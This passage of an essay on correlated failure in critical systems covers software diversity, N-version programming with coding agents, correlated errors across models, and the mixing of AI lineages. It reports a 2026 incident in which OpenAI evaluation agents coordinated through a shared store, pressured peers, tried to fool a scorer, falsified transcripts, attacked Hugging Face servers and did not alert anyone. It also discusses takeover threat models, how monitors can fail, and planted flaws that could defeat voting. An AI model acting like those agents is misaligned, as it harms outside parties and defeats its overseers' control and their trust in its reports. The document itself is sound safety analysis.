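| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

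About 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003, so a company would have gained little protection by running half its servers on each. Windows 2003 and Red Hat had almost no flaws in common. On stripped-down servers, 130 flaws affected two systems, 43 affected three and only seven affected four or more. Three of those seven, including one that affected six systems, were in the software for TCP, a protocol that all internet computers need. These three let an attacker stop a machine but not read or change its data. Garcia and colleagues found that reassuring, but a hospital also needs its machines to keep running.

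The evidence has gaps. An earlier version, *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011), warns that the database counts flaws, not break-ins. It also cites Rajnovic, who found that 21% of 2,356 flaws in a different American database affected more than one vendor, although many of those may have been in applications rather than operating systems.

Results for applications are similar. In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Han, Gao and Deng examined flaws published in 2007 and found 410 that affected more than one application. Only 29 of these affected products that could replace each other, such as two web servers. But they found attack code for 20 of the 29, and in 14 cases the same code worked on every affected product. When one product ran on several operating systems, a flaw in it was usually present on all of them, but attackers mostly needed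 different code for each system.

Software diversity therefore protects against outsiders when the products have separate histories, though the protection is less clear for programs written separately to one specification. But Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* describes almost every American company as a nearly pure monoculture, mostly because uniformity is cheaper.

### The CrowdStrike outage

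On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that organisations install deep inside Windows to watch for intruders. The update made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and reading past the end of the list crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost services, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

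Falcon also runs on Apple and Linux computers, but those didn't crash, because CrowdStrike had sent the file only to Windows machines. Important services that organisations ran on Linux therefore stayed up, as Geer and colleagues would have predicted. This was partly luck, since users had reported earlier that year that a Falcon update crashed some Linux machines.

The outage also exposed a weakness in the 50% cap. The computers that failed were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but they did so much harm because Falcon was popular with large organisations that many people depend on. A regulator who counted only operating systems would have missed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* notes that there is no agreed measure of monoculture or threshold for it.

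CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to start most of the crashed machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Ten days later the company said that about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online. This is good evidence that manual recovery can work, but CrowdStrike was helping its customers and published instructions within hours, and the disks were intact.

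In June 2017 attackers used the same kind of channel, the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread malware called NotPetya that made disks unreadable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. According to Wired, the only usable copy Maersk found of the records that controlled its network was in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

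After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began sending such updates to a few machines first. This would have caught the July fault, which appeared immediately, but not a malicious update designed to activate only after every machine had it. A company that introduces a new AI model at one site before the others would have the same problem if the model intended to defect only once it was at every site.

### An attacker that needs no exploit

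Software diversity protects a company by making outside attackers do more work, because they must find a different flaw to exploit in each kind of system. A defecting AI system already has permission to run the pumps or open the breakers, so it doesn't need to exploit a flaw. A water company could run its agents on four operating systems, each with randomised memory, and still have one model making the decisions on all four.

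Using a mix of software would still hinder AI systems that tried to reach things outside their own jobs, such as a protected store of backups. But it will hinder them less as automated systems like those in the 2025 DARPA contest make flaws cheaper to find.

Mixing model lineages corresponds to mixing operating systems. A counterpart to randomised layout would be a cheap, automatic way to make copies of one model differ in whatever might lead them to defect. It could help without making the copies more loyal on average. If it turned a 1% chance that all copies defect into a near certainty that about 1 in 100 do, the loyal copies could report or outvote the defectors, and the company would learn that it had a problem.

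Developers can vary a model by changing the random choices made during training. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of one language model on the same task, changing only such choices. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary questions. But on questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Copies that perform alike in testing can therefore behave very differently in unfamiliar situations, and a chance to defect would probably be unfamiliar.

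This is weak evidence about motives, because the model was tiny by present standards and the differences were in how it read sentences. If a disposition to seek influence arises because it helps a system do well in training, as Christiano suggested, every copy might acquire it whatever the random choices. Engineers know exactly what randomising a program's memory layout changes, and that the program will still work. Nobody can yet randomise a model's motives without affecting its competence, or check afterwards that the randomisation worked. A wrong memory address is also easy to notice because it crashes the program, whereas a copy with unwanted motives might work perfectly for months.

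A company could instead move the copies between stations without notice, hide from each copy which others are on duty, and hand some stations to human crews on randomly chosen days. A copy that would defect only alongside many others would then be less sure that enough of them were in place. Clark and Wilson recommended random assignment against human conspirators for a similar reason. But the uncertainty would help little if the copies were all waiting for a public event, such as a war or a national blackout, because every copy would learn of it wherever it was working.

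## Do independently built programs and models fail together?

Mixing Windows with Linux protects a company because the two systems were developed separately. Engineers can also create this separation on purpose for a single job, such as controlling an aircraft's wing flaps. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voting program outputs the answer that most of them give.

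Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to voting among spare processors. The three processors in Petro Rabigh's safety controllers all ran one program, so their vote could catch a faulty processor but not a programmer's mistake. A vote among separately written programs can catch both, provided the programmers make different mistakes. If three versions failed independently, voting would cut a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million, the same improvement it gives processors.

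### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Airbus and the Swedish railways were already using pairs of such programs. Some supporters of the method had argued that it would allow cheaper testing, or even that buyers could order the programs by post from hobbyists.

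Twenty-seven students wrote the programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, checking 15 conditions such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

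Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code that compares this experiment with a recent one. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

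One pair of versions shows how strong the connection could be. A Virginia version failed 2,297 times and an Irvine version 936 times. If those failures had been unrelated, the two versions would have failed together about twice (2,297 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000). They failed together 325 times, although their programmers worked at opposite ends of the country.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed these errors on gaps in the students' mathematics, because the specification was clear on both points.

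Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one short program and said that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. Eckhardt and Lee, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, had explained why in 1985. Their model starts with the share of all possible versions that would fail on a given input, which measures how hard that input is. If every input were equally hard, failures would be independent. When difficulty varies, the chance that two versions both fail on a random input is

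(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance can't be negative, so in this model separately written versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. Ghanem's formula for a builder and a reviewer is a variation on this.

Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and a tenth of versions fail on each of the rest. Any one version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they fail together on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1).

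Voting still helps in this example. At least two of the three versions fail on 2.8% of the hard inputs, or 28 of every 100,000 inputs overall. A single version fails on 100 of every 100,000, so voting prevents 72% of the failures. It would prevent 99.7% if the versions failed independently.

Knight and Leveson had some direct evidence for this explanation. They asked the students which parts of the problem had been most difficult, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

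### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Cost was always the main practical objection to N-version programming, since three teams cost about three times as much as one. AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to such agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 went on to the million random inputs.

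| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed together nearly four times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Changing the language or the coding tool did not eliminate these shared failures. Among the 21 versions that failed at all, there are 210 possible pairs. In 121 of them, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs came from different coding tools.

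Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

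Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and took a majority vote in each. The groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single versions. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Failures can be strongly correlated even when voting helps a lot, because voting removes most errors that few versions share but does little against an error that many share. The published figures fit a simple model in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, as 5,406 of the 17,296 groups do. The average is then 5,406 × 419 ÷ 17,296, or 131 failures per group, which matches what Ron and colleagues measured. In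 this model, voting hardly helped against the shared error, which affected 37.5% of single versions and still caused 31% of groups to fail. It removed nearly all other failures, including the worst version's 10,469, because the other two members of a group seldom failed on the same inputs.

That one version caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the remaining 47 would have averaged about 173 failures each, so much of the drop from 387 to 131 came from outvoting a single bad program. Outvoting it is still useful, because it had passed its acceptance tests and a company would not have known which version to discard.

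Ron and colleagues used one specification and generated one program for each combination, so another run would give somewhat different numbers. The specification had been public for 40 years, so the models may have seen it, or programs written for it, during training. The programs did small calculations with a single right answer, while a water company's agents would seldom have such clear-cut work.

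### Models from different developers

Agents that run a service make decisions as well as write programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the decisions of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. This happened 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where chance would give 13%.

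After Kim and colleagues adjusted for differences such as accuracy, two models from the same developer shared more wrong answers than two from different developers, but only by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this overlap may come from questions that have an especially tempting wrong answer or an incorrect official answer.

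Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75^20). Part of the difference is reasonable, because competent recruiters would reject some of the same people. But an applicant whom one model misjudged could not rely on the next model to rank them accurately.

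In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different developers, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

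Spiro's measure of error makes the models look more alike than they are. It subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, and every model faced the same outcomes. Three forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. This makes the comparison with human forecasters uncertain unless the human figures come from equally difficult questions. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

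Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, conclude from earlier studies, including that of Kim and colleagues, that a model's provider is a weak guide to its independence. They propose measuring independence from the text that models write. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file-compression program to see how much two models' answers had in common. Compression works by finding repeated patterns, so two similar texts take up less space when compressed together. If C is the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

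(C(x and y together) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose x compresses to 1,000 bytes, y to 1,200, and both together to 1,700. The distance is (1,700 − 1,000) ÷ 1,200, or about 0.58. Texts with nothing in common would score close to 1 and identical texts close to 0. Tieman and Markou also repeated the calculation after scrambling the characters in each text, to subtract the similarity that came only from using the same letters and symbols.

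They then tested the models on ten sets of questions unrelated to the prompts. On all ten, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for how capable the models were and how similar their answers were in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, which is weak. The rate of shared wrong answers above chance was about half as high for the least similar pairs as for the most similar ones. Similarity of meaning alone did not predict shared failure.

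A company could use this method without access to a developer's training data, so it is more practical than asking suppliers what their models have in common. But it would only be a rough screening tool. The result depends on the scrambling step, since the unadjusted distance pointed slightly the other way. Tieman and Markou also did not test AI agents at work or check whether a group of models chosen this way performs better.

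### How many voters are ten agents worth?

A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent voters. If N voters are equally reliable and the average correlation between any two voters' errors is r, they are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent voters. The formula comes from averaging. Mistakes that are unrelated tend to cancel out in an average, while shared mistakes remain however many voters there are. The result is the number of independent voters whose average would be equally steady.

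In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured r for small language models. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, so the price reflects the group's estimate. Their agents answered questions with two possible answers, many of them about common misconceptions. On average, r was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. Ten copies are therefore worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent voters, and ten agents from different families 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.40), or about 2.2.

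| Number of agents | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Middle of Spiro's human range (r = 0.2) | Different families (r = 0.40) | Same model (r = 0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

As the number of agents grows, the effective number levels off at 1 ÷ r. A company with a thousand copies of one model would gain more independence by using three models from different families than by adding more copies. Begin and colleagues saw the same ceiling in practice. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than the 70% for one agent alone.

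They traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. This worked nearly as well as adding a second family of models and required only a change of instructions.

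The numbers may not carry over to larger models or other work. Begin and colleagues note that questions about misconceptions could raise the correlation, because models learn the same misconceptions from the same public text.

### Shared mistakes and shared intent

As far as anyone knows, the students, coding agents and models in these studies were trying to give the right answer, except for some agents in one experiment that Begin and colleagues instructed to mislead the market. These saboteurs shared an aim, yet the correlation between their errors was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 between honest copies. By the formula, ten saboteurs count as about 2.5 independent voters and ten honest agents as about 1.4, so a bank that chose its payment agents by this measure would have preferred the saboteurs.

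The formula tracks which questions a group gets wrong, not whether its members have the same goals. So the value of r between two model lineages doesn't show whether they would defect together. The similar training that gives models the same misconceptions might also give them similar motives, but none of these studies tested that. Tieman and Markou's measure has the same limitation, since a model that hid its intentions would write ordinary answers to ordinary prompts.

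Spiro's result bears on defection in a different way. In Christiano's account, each AI system behaves as long as it expects a joint takeover to fail, so deciding when to defect partly depends on forecasting. If models from three developers make similar forecasts from the same news, they might all conclude at about the same time that a takeover would succeed, without communicating. That would make coordination easier, but only for models that want to defect.

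Shared mistakes also help a defector that has no allies, because it can exploit errors that honest systems have in common. In the coding-agent experiment, random inputs triggered the shared geometry error 419 times in a million. Someone who knew about the error and could choose the inputs could trigger it every time with a long, flat triangle, much as an informed attacker can pick the fatal pair of substations. One dishonest voter would make this easier still. If 18 of the 48 versions are faulty, 61% of pairs include at least one faulty version, and a dishonest third voter could win the vote by giving the same wrong answer. Without a dishonest voter, only 31% of groups of three fail.

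If a company used coding agents to write all three versions, the agents could also plant the same flaw in each one on purpose. Acceptance tests would probably not reveal it. Even the accidental geometry error, at 419 failures in a million, had a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. An agent could tie a planted flaw to an input that random testing would almost never produce, such as one exact combination of readings.

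Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. To show that two versions fail together less than once in a billion inputs, a company would have to run billions of tests. Tests for defection would also have to include the situation the AI systems were waiting for.

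The voting rule is easier to change. Under a majority vote, two versions with a planted flaw outvote one without it. Knight and Leveson described systems that compare a pair of programs instead. On the Airbus A310, a large enough disagreement disconnects the flap control system, and the crew use backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turns the signals red. Under such a rule, one version without the flaw is enough to stop a dangerous action, so it would be worth paying people to write one version even if agents wrote all the others.

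But any one version can then stop the service needlessly, just as either of two safety processors can shut down a plant that is working properly. That is acceptable for a train, which is usually safe when stopped. On a power grid, an adversarial version could cause an outage simply by disagreeing with the others.

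## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Researchers kept the programs in the voting experiments apart, so their shared failures came from similar training or from inputs that were hard for all of them. OpenAI also meant to keep its agents apart when it tested their hacking skills in July 2026. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case so far of many AI agents acting together against their operators' rules.

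Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August 2026. Three researchers, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period.

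OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. This is a more serious weakness, and it is the same problem as having two approvers that run on one model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied, so many of the counts below are approximate.

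### Impossible tasks and a shared service

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. It launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough computing budget to keep trying for days. It also switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

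Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But all the sandboxes fetched software from one internal store, where agents could see traces of one another's activity. In Rausand's terms, the store was the coupling factor, like the backup mobile network that let attackers reach the second Polish heat plant.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the tasks they discussed during the incident, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

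Nobody had given the agents a plan, but their training had prepared them to coordinate. OpenAI trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool. After the incident, it reviewed its training records and found that some agents had improvised message boards without the tool since May, and that training had reinforced the habit. One of the models that took part in July had gone through that training. The agents also seemed to understand very terse messages from unfamiliar agents. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

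### Assignments, vetoes and sacrifices

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the published description of the test and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. The agents therefore spent days on projects to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

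The agent that started the board handed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the second agent. Agents specialised, passed jobs on, and agreed on words for claiming a job, pausing work and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

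The agents' cooperation often broke down. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another complained that its peers were ignoring requests to pause. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Still, METR thinks the group did things that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done.

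Some of these achievements depended on agents risking their own tasks. To learn how the scorer worked, an agent might have to run an experiment that could crash its sandbox or end its run. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, often agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent with a large budget hesitated, noted that its chance of success might already be close to zero, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." METR found several cases in which the volunteer's run crashed or ended.

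Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have given up little. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign that any of them tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. The incident gives operators little reason to hope that instances would undermine a joint defection by putting their own tasks first, at least when they are copies of one model.

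### The attack and the agents that stayed out

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a flaw that let it read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By the end, agents had run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

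METR analyzed the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked, 89 hoped for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. About 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers but ran here without its usual safeguards. These shares don't show that Sol was less likely to join, because they also depend on how many agents of each model OpenAI ran. Both models came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence of how other developers' models would behave. METR also notes reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, but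 these don't show whether models from different developers would cooperate with one another.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of one that saw others taking over Hugging Face's servers: "clearly unethical. We won't." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. This share doesn't measure how many copies would defect in ordinary work, because nearly all the agents on the board had gone looking for ways to cheat.

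The agents had developed something like a two-person rule, though the second agent usually approved. Objections sometimes worked. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner from a hijacked computer to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the plan because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

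Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning resembles how defection spreads in Christiano's account of a revolt.

Christiano also expected other AI systems to oppose or report one that misbehaved alone. In the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about 1 in 170,000. Their silence therefore almost certainly had shared causes. Some of the few who considered it thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead.

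A missing reporting channel would be easy to add, but nobody has yet shown that agents under pressure from hundreds of peers would use it. OpenAI now says it is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible.

### What stopped the agents

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI replaced the software store after an outage, which erased an earlier message board | Agents had a new board within a day of the tests restarting |
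| 12 July | Many agents stopped running at the same moment | The attack shrank, but other agents continued |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out | Agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the test and shut the message channels | The activity ended, and OpenAI shut down the models involved over the following days |

None of these stops came from agents changing their minds. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at once on 12 July, but thinks something outside the agents' control probably killed them. The 11 agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by then. Losing these hubs may have broken up the group, as losing hubs broke up the simulated networks of Albert, Jeong and Barabási. But many other agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, so it is hard to tell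 how much the coordinators mattered.

Hugging Face's response supports Jackson's view that defenders can act before they know the cause. The company cut off the intruders on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Some of the remaining agents seemed to take the lockout for a technical fault and decided to wait. But the lockout protected only Hugging Face. Agents went on to gain administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI, and OpenAI didn't notice until a security alert on 19 July.

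Messages and keys also outlasted the agents that left them. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted the first group's signatures. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. An operator who switches off every defecting instance would therefore also have to remove what they left behind, or new instances could resume the work.

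Nobody depended on the agents' work, so OpenAI could stop the test, disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and shut down the whole model family, though this delayed its research. Many operators would lack this advantage. A power company whose agents ran its substations would need the trained crews and hand-operated switches described earlier before it could act as quickly.

OpenAI could also have acted sooner. On 27 June, its responders traced an alert to agents that were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI would have lost some test results by stopping the run in June, so even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified stopping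 it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### How close this came to a takeover attempt

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, gave a personal view that goes further than the report. Six months earlier, the typical known case of AI cheating was a single agent editing the tests for its own code. To Cotra, the incident felt more than halfway from that case to a full AI takeover. She based this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to falsify records. She expected that within about six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. People might then keep supplying that group with computing power and newer models until it controlled the company.

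OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and bad influence from peers all at once. OpenAI has an interest in that reading, although its summary also calls the incident a "warning shot". Before METR's report came out, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be true of the agents' aims. The same article also suggested that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating, but METR later found that they often knew it was unintended.

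Cotra's "more than half" is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. Many people would have doubted beforehand that hundreds of instances would cooperate, yet they did so within days. The agents attacked other systems to get a passing score on a test, which is a much narrower aim than power. They also faced a common obstacle, the scorer, so general-purpose cheating was useful to agents with different tasks. AI systems that run waterworks, payments and substations would have no such common obstacle, so they would need another reason to act together, such as a shared disposition from training.

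The falsified records matter more directly for recovery. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, though it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Investigators of a real defection would need records from a system the agents could not reach.

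OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have changed the outcome. In an evaluation it ran afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims come from the company and rest on tests designed with hindsight, and the monitoring works only if agents write down their plans openly. The agents in July did so, and they showed little interest in hiding from people. METR found them preoccupied with deceiving the automated scorer. Even then, they tried to falsify the record of their actions but not of their reasoning. A group of agents that meant to take control of the company would have a strong reason to hide both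 their actions and their reasoning.

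## Proposals to mix AI lineages across critical roles

Both models in the July attack came from OpenAI. An operator who fears that copies of one model would act together could give related jobs to models of different lineages. A power company might use one developer's model to dispatch its plants and another's to check the orders. A government might prohibit any single lineage from running the country's grid, payments and freight together. Whether this would help depends on whether models of different lineages would still conspire, and on how many a conspiracy would need.

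### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the main case for mixing, in a discussion of AI systems that answer questions at a superhuman level. People could ask several such systems how to make AI safe and have some check the others' answers. The usual objection is that the systems would lie for reasons of their own and cover for one another. Drexler thought such collusion would be fragile because people choose the circumstances in which the systems work.

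He argued that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who interact repeatedly, can see each other's actions, and know that they are all in the same position. It gets harder as the number of actors grows and as their abilities, knowledge, histories and objectives diverge. It is harder still if each actor decides only once, without seeing the others' decisions, and if the plot fails unless everyone joins. Engineers already have ordinary reasons to create most of these obstacles. Competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers, and a system that checks one calculation doesn't need information about the rest of the company's work.

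Adding critics makes a plot more likely to be reported only if they don't all act alike. Suppose a plot fails if any of 20 critics reports it, and each critic has a 5% chance of doing so. If the critics are independent, the chance that at least one reports the plot is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 100 critics, it is over 99%. But if all the critics are copies that act alike, the chance stays at 5% however many there are. The silence of the 1,200 agents in July shows how badly the assumption of independence can mislead.

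Drexler's 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes how an organisation might divide its work along these lines. Some models compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, advised by other models that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor budgets and milestones and report to people. The restatement also lists restricted communication as a separate obstacle to collusion, which the 2019 version didn't do.

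Some critical jobs suit these conditions much better than others.

| Condition that hinders collusion | Approving large payments | Dispatching a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Many different systems | Several models can judge each request | Some orders must go out within seconds, so few can take part |
| Little communication | Each model can see the request alone | Dispatchers, plants and neighbouring grids exchange data constantly |
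| Single decisions, no memory | A fresh copy can judge each request | Every order depends on the ones before it |
| Limited view of others' actions | The bank can hide the other votes | Anyone connected can measure the grid's frequency and voltage |
| One informer can spoil the plan | A suspicious payment can wait for a person | The damage may be done within a minute |

### Yudkowsky's objection

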